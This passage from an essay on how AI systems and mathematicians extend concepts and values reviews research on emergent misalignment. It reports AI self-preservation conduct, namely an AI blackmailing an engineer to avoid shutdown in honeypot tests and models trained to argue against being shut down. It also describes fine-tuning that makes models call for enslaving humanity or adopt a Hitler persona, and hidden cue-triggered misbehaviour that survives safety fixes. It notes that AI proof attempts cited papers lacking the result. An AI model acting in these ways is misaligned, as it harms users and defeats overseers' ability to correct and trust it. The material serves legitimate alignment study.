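More varied training can help a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. So even when the training data could distinguish two goals, a system may learn the wrong one.

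Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the problem without moving the coin in training. Their agent explored 50 new levels without receiving any reward. An algorithm then compared what it had seen there with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. They tested four agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

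| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Has conventional training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of the two candidate goals | 65.42% |
| Pursues the candidate that a person chose | 71.70% |

The first row matters as a baseline because an agent moving right often hits the coin by accident. Conventional training improved on that baseline by less than 4 percentage points, while a single answer from a person led to a gain of 16. Averaging the goals gave a smaller gain without human help, which is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong's idea of compromising between candidate goals.

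The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the best agent had 100,000 steps of practice on the new kind of level, guided by its own estimate of the reward, and the conventional agent had none. The algorithm is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it found the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues called the result a first step and hoped the method would work elsewhere. Since then, much of the evidence on how goals extend has come from language models, where listing the candidates is far harder.

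### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write computer code with security flaws. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of their January 2026 paper in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and Nature Asia reports in English that they found it in several models.

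The insecure code alone does not explain the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not occur when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, or when the code was secure.

The training examples contained only code, so they fit at least two extensions. The model could write bad code and otherwise behave as before, as anyone fine-tuning a model on a narrow task would expect, or it could become generally malicious.

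Owain Evans, who worked on the study, suggested an explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. A chatbot plays the character of an assistant, and fine-tuning changes that character. The model's original training text contains few people who secretly sabotage Python code but are kind and honest in everything else, so a generally bad character fits better. If Evans is right, the model keeps the character coherent instead of keeping the assistant's old behaviour outside coding.

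*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives some support for this. It reports that models can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but that the general solution, misbehaving across tasks, is measurably more stable and efficient. Training seems to favor the simpler solution, much as we prefer n² to more complicated formulas, except that here the simpler solution is the harmful one. Experts surveyed before seeing the result failed to predict it.

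In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. Much of how training extends to new situations therefore seems to depend on what the model learned before fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a less harmful solution that fitted the training data equally well, but had no clear success.

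Even harmless examples can change a model's character. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 facts about someone's tastes and life, including a liking for Wagner. The researchers had carefully excluded politics from the data, but the model began to give its name as Adolf Hitler and to express Hitler's political views. Each fact fits many people, but only Hitler fits all 90, so someone checking the examples one at a time would have seen only a change in taste. Similarly, several weak conditions in mathematics can together force an extension.

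### Remedies that leave a trigger

Evans's team tried adding good examples, so that the data would no longer fit a generally malicious assistant. In a dataset of mostly normal recipes, only those containing fish or seafood included a harmful ingredient. The trained model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but something like stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

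The good recipes showed that the model shouldn't always be harmful, but the data still fit both "harmful in seafood recipes" and "harmful whenever the sea comes up". The model learned the broader rule. Few safety tests would include a question about shipping, so the model could easily have passed safety testing.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies for misalignment: diluting bad data with good, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that gives an innocent reason for the bad behaviour. All three made models look better in ordinary tests, but the misalignment could return when a question contained certain cues, some of which would be hard to guess in advance.

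### A broader replication

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured changes in eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, using questions on subjects the training didn't cover. On their scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result.

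Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same questions with good answers, the scores stayed near zero, so the higher scores depended on the bad answers and not just on the extra training.

Fine-tuning on insecure code, the original example, had a surprisingly weak effect. The models gave essentially no misaligned answers on average to the eight questions from the first study, but the broader test found that discrimination increased by 0.18. This is only partly a failure to replicate, because the original study used different models, including GPT-4o, and its questions did not test for discrimination in the same way.

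Both extreme scores have other possible explanations. Ministral also became less capable and much less coherent, so some of its apparent misalignment may be general damage to the model. The fine-tuning method left a large part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, which may be why it barely changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

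Perhaps the most useful result is that models with the same score can behave very differently. Among pairs of models with identical scores on the original eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Two models can get the same score on a short test and still have learned different things, just as two formulas can match at a few points and differ elsewhere.

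### Good behaviour also spreads

Good behaviour learned in a narrow setting might spread to other situations, if bad behaviour can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one trained for equally long on the usual data in 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and significantly worse in three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

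The researchers then restricted the new conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. The health conversations fit both "be honest about medicine" and "be honest", and the model seems to have learned something closer to the broader rule, as its designers wanted.

The tendency that makes emergent misalignment dangerous can therefore also be useful. But Evans points out that nearly any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want a very particular kind of good behaviour almost all the time. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is about 100 pages long, and a model that became nicer in some general way might still get many of the details in it wrong.

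### Principles or examples

Developers could also reduce the ambiguity by teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as showing it examples. The most detailed test so far comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three "honeypots", invented situations in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

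| Further training | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar honeypots in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Every example in the second row shows an AI turning down a temptation much like those in the test, but the rate barely fell. Those examples are consistent with both "behave ethically" and "refuse this kind of temptation". Adding the reasoning lowered the rate much more.

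The last row is even more striking because the training was quite unlike the test. The model was trained on examples of advice to users facing a dilemma, then tested in situations where it faced the dilemma itself and could act. The examples did not show whether a model that advises well should also act well, but the model extended the behaviour as its designers wanted. It also did best overall on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

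These results don't completely separate the effect of principles from the effect of examples. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the misalignment rate rose to 19 per cent. The rewriting probably improved the advice as well as the reasons given for it, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the reasons.

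Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, neither of which targeted the honeypots. In their best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. But after such training, models still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name. The designers wanted the model itself to have good values, but part of what it had learned was about a character called Claude.

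de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a simpler and better controlled test. They wanted a small model to put a box around the final answer to every question, but trained it only on mathematics. They then counted boxed answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas:

| Training on boxed mathematical answers | Boxed answers to other questions |
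|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
| With a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| With an irrelevant sentence about the question being one of a larger set | 62.5% |

The examples alone fit both "box every answer" and "box mathematical answers", and the model mostly learned the narrower rule. The word "always" in the added sentence rules out the narrower rule, but the sentence only states the broader rule and gives no reason for it.

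The irrelevant sentence in the third row does not mention boxes, yet it produced much of the same effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5 and 62.5 per cent. Without this control, readers could easily have credited the whole improvement to the rule's content. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments have no equivalent control, so a similar effect might account for part of their results.

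Explanations in training answers can also strengthen bad behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models to argue against being shut down, and the behaviour was strongest when the answers gave the fullest explanations of why the model's continued operation mattered. In one test, a model acting as a university help desk assistant kept arguing for its own usefulness after the user repeatedly asked for a short incident note. Explanations seem to help a model extend whatever they support, so developers still have to choose the right principles.

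An extension that works at first may not last. De la Fuente and Conmy examined a model that other researchers had trained to accept impermanence, which should make it less inclined to protect itself. They found that later training on ordinary, harmless material could erase the new behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better when the model had first been trained on documents about the principles, or when its training had included some of its own ordinary answers from the start.

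Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents persisted through further reinforcement learning. However, that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test than training on unrelated tasks.

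## How far the mathematical lessons apply to values

The examples used to train an AI system usually fit more than one rule, and so do the cases a mathematical concept originally covered. Mathematicians have mostly handled this ambiguity well. Whether people and AI systems can do the same with values depends on why mathematicians succeeded, and some of the reasons have no counterpart in ethics.

### From equality to votes for women

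In 1776 the American Declaration of Independence stated that "all men are created equal". Its writers did not mean that women should vote, and the United States Constitution let states deny women the vote until 1920. Yet Armstrong argued in the AXRP interview that we can follow a fairly straight line from that statement to women's suffrage.

Campaigners for women's rights reasoned much as Dedekind did when he took a law that held for positive differences and declared it valid for negative ones. They declared that a principle men applied to one another held for everyone. In 1848 a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, adopted a declaration that "all men and women are created equal".

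Extending equality also meant keeping some old properties and dropping others. Armstrong points out that people's feelings about fairness conflict, and that we can make almost any behaviour seem fair or unfair by describing it differently. Legal equality preserves some of these feelings and ignores others. For example, it allows one person to be far richer than another. Armstrong thinks that if people started again from the same feelings, they might arrive at a different kind of equality and organise society around that. Legal equality is therefore one reasonable way to extend those feelings, but not the only possible one.

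Human rights were also easier to extend because there is a clear line between humans and other animals. Armstrong notes that some of the fiercest disputes about human rights concern embryos and fetuses, where the line is less clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, human rights would be harder to define. He suggests that people could either include beings near the line or avoid creating them. The extension therefore succeeded partly because there were few hard cases, and future technology could create many more.

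### Simpler values that cover more cases

Mathematicians often extend a concept by finding a broader one that includes it. Repeated addition, for instance, is now a special case of multiplication. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a similar process, in which an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler values that apply more widely. In his clearest example, utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about total welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and also applies to cases they don't cover.

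An agent that extends its values has to balance simplicity against conservatism, which is Ngo's word for preserving its existing values. Utilitarians put simplicity first, so they have to accept many conclusions that other people reject. Someone who extends concern for family and friends to a much wider circle gives up less of what they already value.

Mathematicians make a similar trade-off, but an agent that systematizes its values can lose much more. Extending multiplication left every old product unchanged. But in one of Ngo's examples, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty is only a means to welfare, and starts lying whenever it is useful. The new value gives a different answer in a case the old one already covered, so by the standard we applied to 2-adic size, it is not an extension.

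Ngo worries that AI systems could change in this way. An AI that values emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy might systematize these values into a goal of gaining influence over people. One that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might arrive at general benevolence. Ngo thinks such changes would be hard to predict or detect, but acknowledges that the whole account is speculative.

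A commenter on the post asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would ever rewrite itself to value W, even if W summarised them. The commenter suggested that the agent could use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values often don't make sense as they stand. For example, many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley towards fewer people, wrong to push somebody into its path, and irrelevant whether we act with a lever or with our hands.

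These three judgements are hard to hold together, much like the three properties of logarithms that Bernoulli's argument showed to be incompatible for negative numbers. Ngo is right that something has to change, but we could give up one judgement or add an exception, as another commenter suggested, instead of replacing everything with one simple value. Ngo also observes that people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do.

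### Finding out that an extension is bad

In 1758 Euler conjectured that in any polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, if we count the mitre lines as edges. The general formula is 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes. Working out what a hole is led mathematicians to homology, which uses algebra to describe holes.

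Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, tested whether a program could repeat this discovery from data on polyhedra and knowledge of linear algebra. The program proposed conjectures and tried to prove them. It identified the Betti number, which counts holes, significantly more often when its conjectures had to be provable. So proof may help mathematicians find good concepts as well as check them.

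Philosophers use counterexamples too. They test a principle such as "maximise pleasure" by seeing what it recommends in the trolley case. A mathematician could refuse to call the picture frame a polyhedron, but could not dispute the count of its vertices, edges and faces. When a moral intuition conflicts with a principle, however, the intuition may be wrong. Philosophers usually adjust both until they fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. Two people can reach different equilibria from the same starting point.

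Proof still helps when people state their values as exact conditions. The theorems about infinite welfare show that certain attractive conditions can't all hold, but not which to give up. Similarly, Hamilton had no proof that he should keep the distributive law and drop the commutative one. His choice looks good largely because quaternions turned out to be useful.

This kind of fruitfulness can be obvious in mathematics. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) compares how Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois treated equations of the fifth degree and higher. Abel proved that no general formula solves them using only arithmetic and roots. Galois then studied the symmetries of the solutions to explain why, and this idea transformed algebra.

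Ethics has no comparable test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that we can watch moral opinion change and consensus form, but can't observe whether the consensus is right. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since people did learn from experience that legal equality was workable. But they also had to judge whether they liked the results, and that judgment relied on the values in question.

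### The extensions nobody remembers

Textbooks contain the extensions that worked, and few mathematicians now know about Scheffler's calculus or the constructions that Hamilton tried before quaternions. Even correct work disappears; Klainerman says, for example, that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof. Armstrong likewise thinks that extensions in physics may look unique only because physicists discarded the others.

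We can't estimate from the famous cases how often mathematicians extend concepts well. If nine attempts in ten failed, the harm to mathematics would be small, because a failed attempt wastes only some of a few people's time. The same failure rate would be alarming in attempts to extend the values of a powerful AI system.

Failures are also harder to recognise with values. People who grow up with an extended value tend to use it to judge the change that produced it. If equality had developed in some other direction, people might now cite that as a success. This makes votes for women weaker evidence that values usually extend well, though it is no reason to doubt that giving women the vote was an improvement.

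### One decision at a time

Mathematicians could keep both cardinals and ordinals, and give "prime" and "irreducible" separate meanings. Lawmakers sometimes split concepts too, as when countries set different ages of adulthood for driving, voting and buying alcohol. But a surgeon must either remove a donor's heart or leave it, however many definitions of death people use. Armstrong's idea of compromising between candidate goals helps only when the choice can be divided, as money can be divided between museums and hospitals.

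People may also disagree about who should extend values. In mathematics, Hamilton and Scheffler could each develop a system without the other's consent. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, who has long written about the role of philosophy in AI safety, argues that AI developers seem to have only two choices, and finds neither acceptable. Developers can impose their own philosophical tradition on everyone else, or they can have AI systems reproduce the whole range of human traditions, perhaps with some compromise between them.

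Mathematicians can also take a long time to prove a result or accept a change without leaving anyone worse off in the meantime. Aggarwal and colleagues date Henri Poincaré's proof of the corrected polyhedron formula to 1895, 137 years after Euler's conjecture. According to *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026), many mathematicians thought a change associated with Dedekind removed the concrete content from their subject, and they accepted it only slowly.

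It took 144 years to get from the Declaration of Independence to votes for women, and the delay harmed women. Schubert's refusal to call quaternions numbers didn't affect anyone's calculations, but a hospital can't put off deciding when a donor has died.

### Definitions under pressure

Suppose a measure scores 10,000 plans by how good they are. It is correct for 9,999 of them, whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The remaining plan is worthless but scores 1,000. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the worthless one, but a system that picks the plan with the highest score gets it every time.

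Mathematicians also look for the cases where a definition is weakest, such as Clausen's paradox and the picture frame, and can then correct the definition before anyone relies on it. A system that optimises for a flawed definition finds the same kind of case and then acts on it.

Mathematicians now face this problem in their own work. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) starts with the goal of solving as many unsolved problems as possible. Pursuing that goal directly produces many incorrect solutions, so Tao adds that someone must verify them. An AI may still produce a correct proof that nobody understands, so he adds that mathematicians must be able to understand the results. People seldom had to state this last requirement when they found proofs themselves, because whoever found a proof normally understood it.

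Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, saw something similar when they gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems. The solutions tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, so most of a solution's text could be sound while its weakest reasoning was at the hardest steps. Some solutions gave only "standard arguments" as the justification for a key step, or cited papers that did not contain the result.

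### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Carlsmith thinks AI systems will often have to extend human concepts, because advanced AI will create situations people have never dealt with. He regards extending concepts as a large part of what philosophers do. One of his examples is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this case, but we may still want it done our way, even if we can't explain what that is.

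Carlsmith suggests that all rational beings might converge on similar mathematics, but that good ethical reasoning may depend on contingent facts about human psychology, which is why he calls it "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy. If he is right, teaching an AI to extend values would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

The mathematical cases make this contrast less sharp. Any rational being who keeps the distributive law will find that (−1)(−1) = 1, but keeping that law is a choice, and Scheffler chose not to. Mathematicians agreed on most such choices because they wanted similar things from the results, such as being able to solve equations. People want more varied things from their values, and an AI might want something entirely different.

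Carlsmith argues that an AI must be both able and disposed to extend concepts in ways people would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the ability, since a superintelligent system would know how people would extend a concept such as manipulation. He worries more about the disposition, because the system might know this and not care.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is also optimistic about capability, arguing that AI could probably imitate whatever enables people to know things about philosophy. Dai is less confident, and thinks AI might overtake people in most fields while its philosophy remains poor or distorted, and that by then it could be too late to stop. Both could be right, since they disagree mainly about which abilities arrive first.

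Carlsmith also thinks people can exaggerate the problem. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once argued that we could not even build an AI that makes paperclips as we understand them, because extreme optimization would drive it towards objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. Carlsmith replies that a concept has to withstand only the optimization that a particular AI will apply to it. It also helps if the AI doesn't maximize; for example, it can act honestly without trying to be as honest as possible.

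Of the 10,000 plans, about 4,000 score at least 60. A system that picks one of these at random will get the worthless one about once in 4,000 tries instead of every time. This is a great improvement unless one bad plan would be fatal. Carlsmith adds that rules can fail in a similar way, because an AI forbidden to do one thing may do the nearest thing the rule doesn't cover.

Many of the most dangerous acts are also easy to classify. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone, copy itself out of its developers' control or lie about its motives. Two people with different concepts of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters. An AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty could be too, and if it is unsure, it can often ask.

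Carlsmith also suggests that borderline cases often matter less. If you value life, you needn't care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. This is true of some cases, but the definition of death mattered because transplant patients' lives depended on it.

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept that AI systems may need to extend correctly from early on. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but emotional rhetoric is less clear. Advanced AI may also be able to predict and influence people far better than parents can predict and influence their children. Asking people whether they approve of the AI's behaviour may not help, because the AI might know that they would approve if it described the behaviour one way and disapprove if it described it another way. Its choice of wording would then already influence them. There may also be no time to ask,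 or the situation may be too complicated for people to understand.

For most difficult philosophical questions, Carlsmith would first build AI systems that reliably avoid obviously dangerous behaviour, then use their help. He worries that this order won't work for manipulation, because the helpers could already manipulate the people they were helping. One commenter replied that any world where this problem arises is already "absurdly dangerous". That seems a fair criticism of building such systems, but it doesn't make the problem easier for anyone who builds them.

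Carlsmith recommends training AI on good examples of people extending concepts to new cases they meet in practice, and studying in secure settings how AI systems revise their own principles. Dai doubts that human judgements would stay reliable if a superhuman system were optimising for them. This is the same problem as with the 10,000 plans, except that the measure here is human approval.

### What AI's mathematical results show

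On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has verified it, and quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

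The Riemann hypothesis is about an extended concept. The series 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … has a finite sum only when the real part of s is greater than 1. Riemann extended the function it defines to every other complex number except 1, and this is the only holomorphic extension. His hypothesis is about where the extended function is zero, so Claude and Alpöge could start from a concept he had already extended and a question he had already asked. Lean can check that a proof follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that those definitions match what Riemann meant.

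There is much less evidence about whether AI can choose good definitions. Between them, the systems tested by Abouzaid and colleagues produced acceptable proofs for seven of the ten problems. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding the right definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but have no concrete proposal for measuring how well AI does it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that commercial language models did surprisingly poorly at noticing homology in data about polyhedra, despite extensive training on the subject. They also wrote, at the end of November 2026, that AI had not yet produced a new concept on its own as clear and significant as homology or a group, the structure mathematicians use to describe symmetries.

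Klainerman concludes that success in proving theorems doesn't show that AI can invent concepts. But Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics, including proposing "insightful definitions", according to Plus Maths. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible, but the lack of great AI-made concepts so far is weak evidence against them, because mathematicians often need decades to recognise that a definition is fruitful and most of AI's major results are only months old. The small program that rediscovered homology also suggests that at least some of the work of inventing concepts can be automated.

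An AI as inventive as Galois might still not care about extending human values the way people would want. This hardly matters in mathematics, where people can use a definition whatever its author's motives. Galois's theory would explain equations just as well if an indifferent machine had written it. With values, the AI that extends a concept may also act on it, in which case its motives affect what happens.

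Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that AI can help mathematicians explore and evaluate questions, but that a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*". He thinks this remains true however capable AI becomes, because the importance of a theorem comes from the value people give it. The same argument applies to human values more generally. But if AI systems were shaping people's opinions, people could keep the right to decide what matters and still lose control of the decision. This is one reason Carlsmith treats manipulation as urgent.
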